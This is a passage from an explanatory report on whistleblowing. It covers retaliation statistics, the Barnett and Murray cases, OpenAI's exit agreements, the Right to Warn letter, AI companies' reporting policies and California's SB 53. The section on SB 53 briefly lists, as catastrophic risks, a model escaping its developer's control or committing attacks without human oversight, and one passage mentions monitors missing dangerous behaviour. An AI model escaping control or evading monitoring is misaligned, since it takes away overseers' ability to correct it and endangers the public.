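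Barnett left Boeing that year and filed a retaliation complaint with the US Department of Labor. He said managers had disparaged him and held back his career because he had raised problems. Boeing denied this. The case was still open in March 2024, when he travelled to Charleston for several days of questioning by lawyers. He died during that visit, aged 62. The county coroner and the Charleston police concluded that he died by suicide.

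In 2025 Barnett's family sued Boeing, alleging that its treatment of him had led to his death. Boeing said it was saddened by his death and had reviewed and addressed his concerns years earlier. It then settled with the family, so no court ruled on the allegation. The official findings on how Barnett died do not attribute his death to retaliation.

### Why published rates differ so much

The highest rates come mostly from studies of publicly known whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They found retaliation in 17 cases and could not tell in another three, which gives their range of 57–67%. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57%, made little or no difference to 23–40%, and helped 17–30%. Their example of someone it helped is Erin Brockovich,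 who exposed pollution by a gas and electricity company. She had never worked for the company, so it could not fire her.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined how large frauds at American companies came to light. In 82% of the cases with an identified employee whistleblower, the whistleblower alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result (quoted in Fulcrum Inquiry, 2007). These were some of the largest frauds of the period, and exposing one could destroy a company, so managers had unusually strong reasons to retaliate.

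In Rothschild and Miethe's survey, about two-thirds of the whistleblowers had lost their jobs or been forced to retire. Rothschild told Joshi (2005), in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, that her search for whistleblowers began with a short article in Parade, an American Sunday magazine. If readers volunteered after seeing it, those who had suffered most probably had the strongest reason to write in. Someone who had reported a fault, been thanked and gone back to work might not have thought of themselves as a whistleblower.

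Surveys of whole workforces avoid this problem and usually find lower rates. In MSPB's 2010 survey, 22% of the reporters whose identity had become known said they had suffered a reprisal. Another 44% said nothing had happened to them, and 7% said managers had given them credit. Thirty years earlier, according to MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), 55% of such reporters believed nothing had happened to them and about 11% had received credit.

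Here too, the reprisal rate depends on which group is counted. Only 43% of those who reported wrongdoing in 2010 said that others had identified them as the source. If none of the rest suffered a reprisal, the 22% rate among those identified works out to about 9% of all reporters (0.43 × 0.22). The rate also depends on how the question is worded. When MSPB asked separately about any "reprisal or threat of reprisal", 36% said yes.

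*Whistle blowers face retaliation* describes a survey of internal auditors, who check their employer's accounts and controls. Only about 8% of respondents said they had experienced retaliation. Finding fault is part of an auditor's job, so managers may resent it less.

One series of workforce surveys does not fit the pattern. According to Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021), the share of American private-sector employees who said they had suffered retaliation, among those who had reported misconduct, rose from 13% in 2007 to 22% in 2013, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Part of the last jump may come from a change in the questionnaire. In 2017 employees could answer only yes or no, but in 2020 they could say that retaliation had followed every report, some reports or none. Someone who had suffered retaliation for one report out of five might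 have hesitated to say yes in 2017. The Initiative's researcher Skip Lowney also suggested in *Spotlight on ECI Research* (2021) that employees had become more aware of what counts as retaliation. The new answer options cannot explain the earlier rise from 22% to 44%. Growing awareness may explain part of it, but some of it could reflect an actual increase in retaliation.

| Source | People covered | What counted | Rate |
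|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Identified employees who exposed large frauds | Alleged firing, forced resignation or changed responsibilities | 82% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | American private-sector employees who reported misconduct, 2020 | Any retaliation they perceived | 79% |
| Rothschild and Miethe | Whistleblowers the researchers sought out | Loss of job or forced retirement | About two-thirds |
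| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | Retaliation described in public sources | 57–67% |
| MSPB | Federal employees known to have reported, 2010 | Reprisal they perceived | 22% |
| *Whistle blowers face retaliation* | Internal auditors | Any retaliation they perceived | About 8% |

### How fame raises the figure

The choice of sample can greatly change the measured rate of retaliation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing. 950 report only inside their organisations, and 20% of them (190 people) suffer retaliation. The other 50 also report outside, and 60% of them (30 people) suffer retaliation. The true rate is 22% (220 of 1,000), but a study of only the external whistleblowers would find 60%.

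Now suppose that journalists write about half of the external whistleblowers who suffered retaliation but only a quarter of those who did not, because punished whistleblowers make better stories. There will then be 15 famous whistleblowers who suffered retaliation and five who did not. A researcher who studies only famous cases will find a retaliation rate of 75%, more than three times the true rate.

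Workforce surveys can underestimate how common retaliation is because they miss people who have lost their jobs. Suppose 220 of 1,000 employees who reported wrongdoing suffered retaliation, and 55 of those 220 lost their jobs. A survey of current employees could reach only the other 165, among 945 remaining whistleblowers, and would find a retaliation rate of about 17% instead of 22%.

There is good evidence that famous whistleblowers are unusual in this way. Half of those in Beri and Baker's dataset first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. By contrast, the Ethics Resource Center found in its survey of American employees that whistleblowers almost always try to solve the problem internally first. In MSPB's 2010 survey, 33% of those who had seen wrongdoing told their immediate supervisor, and 0.6% told the news media.

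The workforce surveys are therefore more relevant than the famous cases to an engineer who is about to raise a problem with a supervisor, while the 82% figure matters more for one who is about to expose a large fraud to a newspaper.

### What makes retaliation more likely

Terry Dworkin and Melissa Baucus (1998) compared internal and external whistleblowers in 33 cases of wrongful firing and found that the external ones suffered more extensive retaliation. Bypassing a supervisor seems to carry some risk even inside a company. In a 2012 report that Lowney cites, 17% of employees who first told their supervisor said they suffered retaliation. The figure was 27% for those who first told higher management and 40% for those who first used a hotline.

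According to the survey report, quoted in IR Magazine's *Retaliation against employees who report corporate misconduct rise*, the differences probably reflect how serious the misconduct was, so they do not prove that hotlines are dangerous. People may also choose a hotline because their supervisor is the wrongdoer. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in another of Lowney's figures: retaliation rose from 12% among people who had told one person or office to 80% among those who had told six. Telling more people may provoke managers, but an employee who suffers retaliation after the first report also has a reason to make a second.

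Retaliation also depends on the kind of wrongdoing reported. Rothschild and Miethe found the most severe retaliation where the misconduct was part of how the organisation normally made its money. The survey of auditors found retaliation more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company's performance, and when the wrongdoing harmed the public. An engineer who reports that the company's main product is unsafe threatens more people than one who reports a colleague's false expenses, because everyone whose bonus depends on the product could lose money. The reports that matter most to the public may therefore be among the riskiest to make.

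Rehg, Near and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, surveyed employees of a US military unit with 9,900 staff, most of them civilians. Whistleblowers of both sexes suffered more retaliation when they had less support from others in the organisation. Women reported more retaliation than men overall. Men with more power suffered less retaliation, but power did not protect women. Women also suffered more retaliation when the wrongdoing was serious. The link with support may be partly circular, since losing colleagues' support is itself a common form of retaliation.

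The study also found that women who had suffered more retaliation were more likely to decide to report again outside the organization. An employer that punishes an internal report to keep a problem quiet may therefore make the problem more likely to become public.

### Does anonymity protect people?

Anonymity ought to reduce retaliation, since an employer cannot deliberately punish someone it cannot identify, but it is difficult to keep in engineering. If only four people have seen a test result, a manager who learns that a regulator has it will suspect all four.

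Some evidence suggests that whistleblowers who report anonymously and are then identified fare worse than those who report openly. In the survey of auditors, managers seemed more likely to punish people who had reported anonymously. Marcia Miceli, who co-wrote the study, suggested that managers saw them as cowardly or disloyal for not coming forward and letting the company respond.

Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity. All four were anonymous at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were identified after leaking government secrets. These cases are weak evidence about ordinary anonymous reports, because a whistleblower who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker also note that being named may have an advantage, because the public can see if the employer retaliates. That probably protects a well-known researcher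 better than a junior programmer whose dismissal no newspaper would cover.

### A dismissal at OpenAI

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination* adds that she had been on leave just before she was fired.

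OpenAI told Beiermeister that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company praised her contributions and denied that she had left because of any concern she had raised there.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue for stronger legal protection. They write that OpenAI fired an employee within weeks of her objecting to a launch and raising child-safety concerns, and they treat her case as part of a pattern. But they concede that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation".

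The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because objecting to risky products is part of a policy executive's job. As an invented example, suppose such an executive has an 80% chance of objecting to something in any three-month period. An unrelated dismissal would then have an 80% chance of following an objection within three months. If retaliation always follows within three months, and an observer initially considers retaliation and an unrelated reason equally likely, the timing raises the probability of retaliation only from 50% to 56% (1/1.8). For an engineer who objects once in ten years, an unrelated dismissal would have only a 2.5% chance of falling in the three months after the objection, so the timing would raise the probability of retaliation to about 98%. The calculation leaves out all other evidence, but it shows why suspicious timing means less for safety staff than for most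 employees.

It would be more informative to know when the colleague first complained, whether the investigators knew about her objections, and what OpenAI had done about similar complaints against other executives. Records of such complaints are normally confidential, partly to protect the person who complained. Journalists can't force a company to produce them, though a court can.

In June 2026, a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in California. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, he says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok. Until a court examines the evidence, outsiders have only his allegation that the firing was retaliation.

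## Reporting channels, confidentiality agreements and outside help

An engineer who decides to report a danger has to choose whom to tell. In a large company, a report usually goes first to a manager, then through a hotline or compliance department to an investigation and, in serious cases, to the board. Some laws now require AI developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but how well a channel works depends on the people who run it.

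### From the manager to the board

Telling a manager is usually the quickest option, because the manager knows the project and may be able to fix a fault the same day. This works if the manager is willing to listen and senior enough to act. Managers are less likely to listen if the fault was their own mistake, or if fixing it would mean missing a deadline on which their bonus depends. Following the conversation with a short email makes it harder for anyone to soften the warning later.

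A hotline lets an employee bypass the manager by telephone or web form, but someone has to receive the report. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, describe a study by Eugene Soltes that tested the reporting systems of almost 250 firms. In a fifth of cases, the attempt to report met an obstacle, such as a bounced email or a disconnected phone line, and one person who answered the phone did not know that the number was the hotline.

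Software can hide a caller's phone number, but the content of a report may still identify the caller. Suppose three of a company's 200 engineers saw a model fail a test. If one of them reports only that the model is unsafe, the report could have come from any of the 200, but an investigator has nothing to check. Naming the test makes the report easy to check but points to the three who saw it. A good hotline therefore lets investigators send questions to an anonymous caller, who can give few details at first and add more after learning who will read them. The company can also audit several teams at once, so that the audit doesn't reveal which team the report came from.

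Some organisations have an ombudsperson, who listens in confidence and explains the options. This helps an engineer who isn't sure whether a concern is serious. An ombudsperson needs to be independent of management, and usually can't investigate or stop a product. An engineer who tells only the ombudsperson may wrongly believe that they have officially notified the company of the problem.

An investigation needs someone who does not answer to the accused, understands the technology and can see the records. If a vice-president ordered a team to skip a test, an investigator whose budget the vice-president controls is a poor choice. Even an independent investigator can miss the problem, because compliance staff are used to finding out whether somebody broke a rule, and an engineer may be worried about a dangerous product that breaks no rules.

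The board can overrule the executives only if it hears about the problem. If every report goes through the chief executive, a complaint about the chief executive may never reach the board. Directors also need technical advice from someone other than the managers they are judging. BART's board did not have such advice when it backed management.

Finally, the company has to tell the engineer who reported a fault what happened. An engineer who hears nothing for three months cannot know whether the company fixed the fault, rejected the warning or lost it, and may reasonably go to a regulator. The company may have to keep a colleague's punishment private, but it can still say whether it investigated and whether it changed the product.

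### When misconduct goes unpunished

Even a well-run hotline achieves little if the company does nothing to the people found to have done wrong. Krügel and Uhl tested how such inaction affects everyone else's behaviour. They divided 354 students in Germany into groups of three, each representing a company. In each of ten rounds, every student chose between a safe option that paid 100 units and a risky one that normally paid 150. Each risky choice carried a 0.3% chance of wiping out the whole group's earnings at the end, as if an outsider had exposed the misconduct.

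In some groups, a student could anonymously report a colleague's risky choice at a cost of 10 units, and the colleague then had a 50% chance of losing that round's bonus. The other groups had no way to report.

| Situation | Share of choices that were risky |
|---|---|
| No reporting; the risky option always paid the bonus | 42% |
| No reporting; the risky option paid the bonus half the time | 30% |
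| Reporting with weak punishment | 56% |

Students reported only about 11% of the risky choices. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a small, uncertain penalty works like a price, so people willing to pay it feel entitled to misbehave. When the punishment was severe and certain, students used the reporting system and misconduct fell substantially.

The finding that a weak system makes misconduct worse is tentative, because the difference between 56% and 42% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). The risky option was also a good bet for the whole group. If all three students chose it every time and nobody reported them, each would earn 1,371 units on average (1,500 × 0.997<sup>30</sup>), compared with 1,000 for playing safe. Some students may therefore have seen nothing wrong with choosing it, whereas few engineers would see nothing wrong with faking a brake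 test. The low rate of reporting is easier to believe, since it fits the evidence that people keep quiet when they expect speaking up to change nothing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to reveal a company's secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even using public facts. A former engineer bound by both can safely say very little about a danger at the company.

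In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. The ban on criticism had no end date. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares that he estimated at about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news outlet Vox published the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them, which meant Kokotajlo could keep his shares. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested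 equity.

Bullock and Arnold point out that the promise did not change the law, so another company could write similar terms. They think a court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can silence people anyway. Someone with $1.7 million in shares who sees a 5% chance of losing them faces an expected loss of $85,000.

In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers sent a letter of complaint about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarises a Washington Post report, the letter alleged that the company's agreements could have penalised staff who took concerns to federal regulators, and that staff had to give up their right to government rewards for whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that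 it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. If the allegation about regulators was right, the agreements were worse than the public dispute had suggested, because an employee who cannot criticise a company in public may still be able to warn a regulator.

OpenAI described its current terms in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. It said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, but not reports inside the company or to regulators. It now uses non-disparagement clauses only when both sides agree not to criticise each other.

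Meta has gone further and enforced such a clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta says she broke a non-disparagement agreement she signed on leaving. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

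### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter known as "Right to Warn". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* quotes their argument that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

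1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. Current and former employees will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism and let employees raise risks with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
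4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was important and, Axios reported, pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members. These channels met only part of the second principle, which also asked for a route to regulators and an independent organisation.

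One objection is that open criticism could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold, who support whistleblower protection, warn that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. OpenAI (2026) still forbids revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the technology's importance to national security. Some details could also help criminals, so a researcher who finds that a model will explain how to make a dangerous virus shouldn't publish the prompt that worked.

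The third principle already makes an exception for trade secrets, so the objection applies mainly to the fourth. An employee can often meet the objection by giving the prompt to a regulator and telling the public only that the safeguard failed. It is harder to decide who may judge that "other processes have failed". Some employees would give up too early if the decision were theirs, while a company could keep a process going indefinitely or label an embarrassing test result a trade secret. An independent organisation with the right expertise could settle such disputes, which is a good reason to take the letter's second principle seriously.

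### What AI developers' policies promise

OpenAI was the first leading AI developer to publish its reporting policy, in October 2024, and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy, which covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and safeguarding powerful models. Google DeepMind and Meta have not published full policies.

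| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its safety rules; a broader one is internal | Google's code of conduct | A summary in its code of conduct |
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors and others working for OpenAI | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Employees and the extended workforce | Meta personnel |
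| Anonymity | Anonymous line with two-way messages | Anonymous line with two-way messages | No evidence of a two-way anonymous line | Planned for AI risks, in a protocol still in development |
| Access to the board | Compliance staff may refer a concern to the board's safety committee | No evidence of a separate channel for complaints about executives | Separate channel for complaints about executives | No evidence of a separate channel for complaints about executives |
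| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The Future of Life Institute rated the whistleblowing policies of nine AI developers on a ten-point scale, using published documents and survey answers. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while the other five, including xAI and DeepSeek, got 1.0 or less. The small differences among the top scores mean little. For example, the institute gave OpenAI no points for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it, and full marks for this would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6. No company got any points for regularly measuring how well its reporting system works.

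Under its published policy, OpenAI (2026) aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. After some investigations, it may also check whether the reporter has suffered retaliation. An employee who raises a concern about AI safety instead gets a review, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. The review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. The employee is told when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for it. This is a reasonable way to handle a technical disagreement, but a poor one if the concern is about the people making the decision.

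The policy protects reports to government bodies, but it lists media leaks and other unauthorised disclosures as misconduct, so employees who go to a journalist take a serious risk. An appendix for the European Union describes limited exceptions. The general definition of who is covered omits former employees, although the same appendix includes them.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, reviewed the new policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI developer and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no right of appeal and could not tell how independent the compliance team was. It also warned that employees may be unable to enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate in court, except where a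 law already protects them. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid.

The weak point in Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is who receives the reports. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president. The officer knows the safety rules well but has an interest in finding that the company has followed them. Anthropic revised the policy in early 2026, adding channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. It has also promised to monitor how well the policy works, and publishing the results would give employees better evidence that it works than any written promise.

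### Help before a disclosure

AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. A company's own lawyers act for the company, even when they are friendly and the employee has confided in them. An independent lawyer can work out which laws cover the concern, read the employee's contracts, and advise on which documents to keep and whom to tell. Employees should contact the lawyer from a personal phone or computer, because their employer may monitor company devices.

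The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, goes further and generally advises people to avoid internal channels. An employer can't deliberately punish a report it doesn't know about, and some SEC figures that AIWI cites also seem to support the advice. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, as had the whistleblowers in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC, but the real ratio could be quite different.

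This advice suits reports of financial fraud better than reports of dangerous products. An executive who learns of a fraud inquiry may destroy evidence, but a company that learns its insulin pump is faulty can stop shipping it within hours, sooner than most regulators could act. An engineer with an urgent safety concern should usually tell the company, and can speak to a lawyer the same day.

Lawyers cannot judge whether an AI model is dangerous, so AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, through which employees can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The employee and AIWI choose the experts together. An employee whose worry turns out to be mistaken can drop it without having accused anyone. AIWI also puts employees in touch with free legal help and offers grants to whistleblowers. Other groups include Psst.org, which supports whistleblowers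 in the technology industry, and Whistleblower Aid, whose lawyers represented Frances Haugen.

Outside help may come late, as it did when the IEEE backed the BART engineers in court only after they had lost their jobs. Employees may also need more basic help, such as an explanation of their employer's reporting policies. AIWI says it has evidence that many people at AI companies do not know, understand or trust these policies.

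### What embedded evaluators can do

Some AI companies now let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced its agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

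Evaluators can help an employee who has a concern because they understand the technology and can examine the evidence themselves. If a researcher suspects that a monitoring system misses dangerous behaviour, an evaluator can test the system and publish the result without mentioning the researcher. The public then gets an independent finding instead of an accusation from an unhappy employee. Evaluators may also ask about a problem before anyone has to raise it.

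An evaluator cannot protect the employee's job. It has no power to order a company to reinstate someone or halt a release, and it can investigate only what its agreement allows. Telling an evaluator is also different from telling a regulator, and the outside authorities listed in OpenAI's policy are all government bodies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI no points for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google got full marks.

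The danger had become clear at the start of October, before either announcement, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, at least two of whom had dealt with outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), by AIWI's co-founder and two co-authors, reports Mikita Balesni's account that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, an employee at any AI company should get written permission before discussing confidential work with an evaluator. Companies could make this unnecessary by naming their evaluators in their reporting policies and stating what staff may tell those evaluators without asking a manager.

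## How the law protects whistleblowers, and where it does not

A law against retaliation lets a fired whistleblower bring a claim for money, and sometimes to get the job back, but it rarely stops the employer from firing them. In the United States, an engineer's rights depend on the industry, the state and what the engineer reported.

### The steps of a retaliation claim

Suppose a mechanic tells her supervisor that their airline has skipped a required inspection of engine bolts, and the airline fires her six weeks later. She must prove four things to win under the federal aviation law.

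To be protected, a whistleblower must have made a protected disclosure, meaning a report whose content, recipient and author all meet the law's conditions. If an airline employee tells her supervisor that a bolt inspection was skipped, her report qualifies because skipping the inspection breaks a safety rule, her supervisor is a permitted recipient, and she works for the airline. A social media post about the same bolts might not qualify. She doesn't have to be right about the inspection, but she needs reasonable grounds for her belief.

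She must show that the airline knew or suspected that the report came from her. Her email to her supervisor does that. If she had used an anonymous hotline, the airline could deny knowing who had called, and she would have to prove otherwise. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove.

A whistleblower who claims retaliation must have suffered an adverse action. Dismissal, demotion and suspension clearly count. American courts generally ask whether the treatment would have discouraged a reasonable employee from reporting, and they may consider coldness from colleagues too minor.

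Finally, she must show a causal link between the report and the dismissal. Under the aviation law's "contributing factor" test, she only has to show that the report more likely than not played some part in the decision, even if the airline also had other reasons. The airline can then defend itself by showing, with "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her even without the report. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends this two-step test as best practice.

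The difference between the two standards of proof can decide a case. Suppose the Labor Department judge who hears the mechanic's claim believes that the report contributed to the dismissal, but thinks it 65% likely that the airline would have fired her anyway for being late. The mechanic would lose if she had to prove that she would otherwise have kept her job. She should win under the contributing-factor test, because the airline must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Courts do not put a number on that standard, but it means highly probable, and 65% falls short.

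If she wins, the airline may have to give her back her job, pay her lost wages and cover her legal fees and other losses.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a fired whistleblower did not have to prove that his employer acted with "retaliatory intent". Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports expressed his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS fired him in February 2012 and said it was cutting jobs for financial reasons. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a manager who fires a whistleblower without malice, perhaps because the team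 finds them difficult after the report, can still break the law.

After Murray's victory, the appeals court ordered a new trial in February 2025, this time because the judge had described a contributing factor too loosely to the jury. The order left Murray without a final judgment thirteen years after he lost his job.

### How often claims succeed

The law professor Richard Moberly (2007) studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law under which Murray sued. Employees won 3.6% of the initial investigations and 6.5% of the appeals to an administrative judge. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended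 the law to those subsidiaries in 2010, so the early figures may understate employees' chances today.

Rulings alone also understate whistleblowers' success, because employers often settle the claims they expect to lose. In the late 2010s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates complaints under more than 20 federal whistleblower laws, upheld only a few percent of them, but roughly a fifth ended in a settlement. Perhaps one complainant in four therefore got something. The figures do not show how many of the failed complaints were justified.

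Claims can take years. The aviation law gives investigators 60 days, but they often take much longer. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who has no final decision after 180 days can take the case to federal court. Walter Tamosaitis waited about five years for his settlement over the Hanford plant, and John Barnett's complaint against Boeing was still open after seven years.

An employee who suffers retaliation has only 90 days to file a complaint under the aviation law and 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. An engineer who spends four months hoping that a demotion was a misunderstanding may lose the right to complain about it under the aviation law.

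### Protection by industry and topic

No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the AI law research group LawAI, describes a patchwork of federal laws for particular industries and subjects, state laws, and rules that judges have developed. For example, separate federal laws cover railway workers and food workers. In many states, employees can also sue if their dismissal violates a clear public policy, but even a lawyer may struggle to predict whether a court will find a violation.

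The aviation law dates from 2000 and covers reports about violations of federal air safety rules. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress explicitly extended it to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. It still offers little protection to an engineer who wants a safety feature that the rules do not require.

Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies with publicly traded shares and protects reports of fraud and breaches of securities rules. An employee can take a claim to a jury even after signing a contract that says otherwise, according to the National Law Review. The law does not protect reports of danger alone, so an engineer at a listed AI company who reports an unsafe model would have to argue that the company misled shareholders about it, as Frances Haugen's complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay for retaliation, but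 the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act's protection applies only to people who have reported to the SEC.

Disclosing trade secrets carries a separate legal risk. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends a regulator secret test results about a danger that breaks no law may therefore risk a lawsuit, even where another law forbids the company to fire them.

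### California and dangers that break no law

Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, so many of their employees would rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It protects employees in every industry who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. They can report to a government agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

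The main gap in the law is that it does not protect reports of serious but legal dangers. In LawAI's example, a company's own tests show that users can get a model to give very effective help with making a biological weapon, and the company releases the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who reports it to the state. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter criticized this kind of gap.

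The California Legislature partly closed this gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Companies do not have to publish how many operations they used, so employees may not know whether the law covers their company. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

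A "covered employee" can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety without identifying a broken law. The danger must result from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

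- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore excludes a cyberattack that a human directs, however many people it harms. It also excludes a model that would kill hundreds of people in separate incidents.

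Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include model theft that leads to harm and a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of a safety team. Engineers who are unsure whether they are covered will probably have to sue to find out.

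Under California's SB 53, covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to deal with the problem. It is unclear whether members of Congress count as a federal authority. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the law would not protect someone who reported only to them.

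Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports and responses every quarter with their officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. LawAI found that employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but that the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause" for the belief. Someone who uses the channel sincerely but on weak evidence could lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53, which does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify them.

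Employees who sue benefit from the contributing-factor test and can ask a court to block the retaliation while the case continues. Such an order could help them more than compensation years later. When deciding whether to grant one, the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The state's own fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

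SB 53 also helps employees outside the safety team, though less directly. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and it forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking these rules is illegal, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. A programmer who learns that the company skipped a test it had promised to run has much better protection than one who merely thinks the model is too dangerous.

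### How late amendments narrowed SB 53

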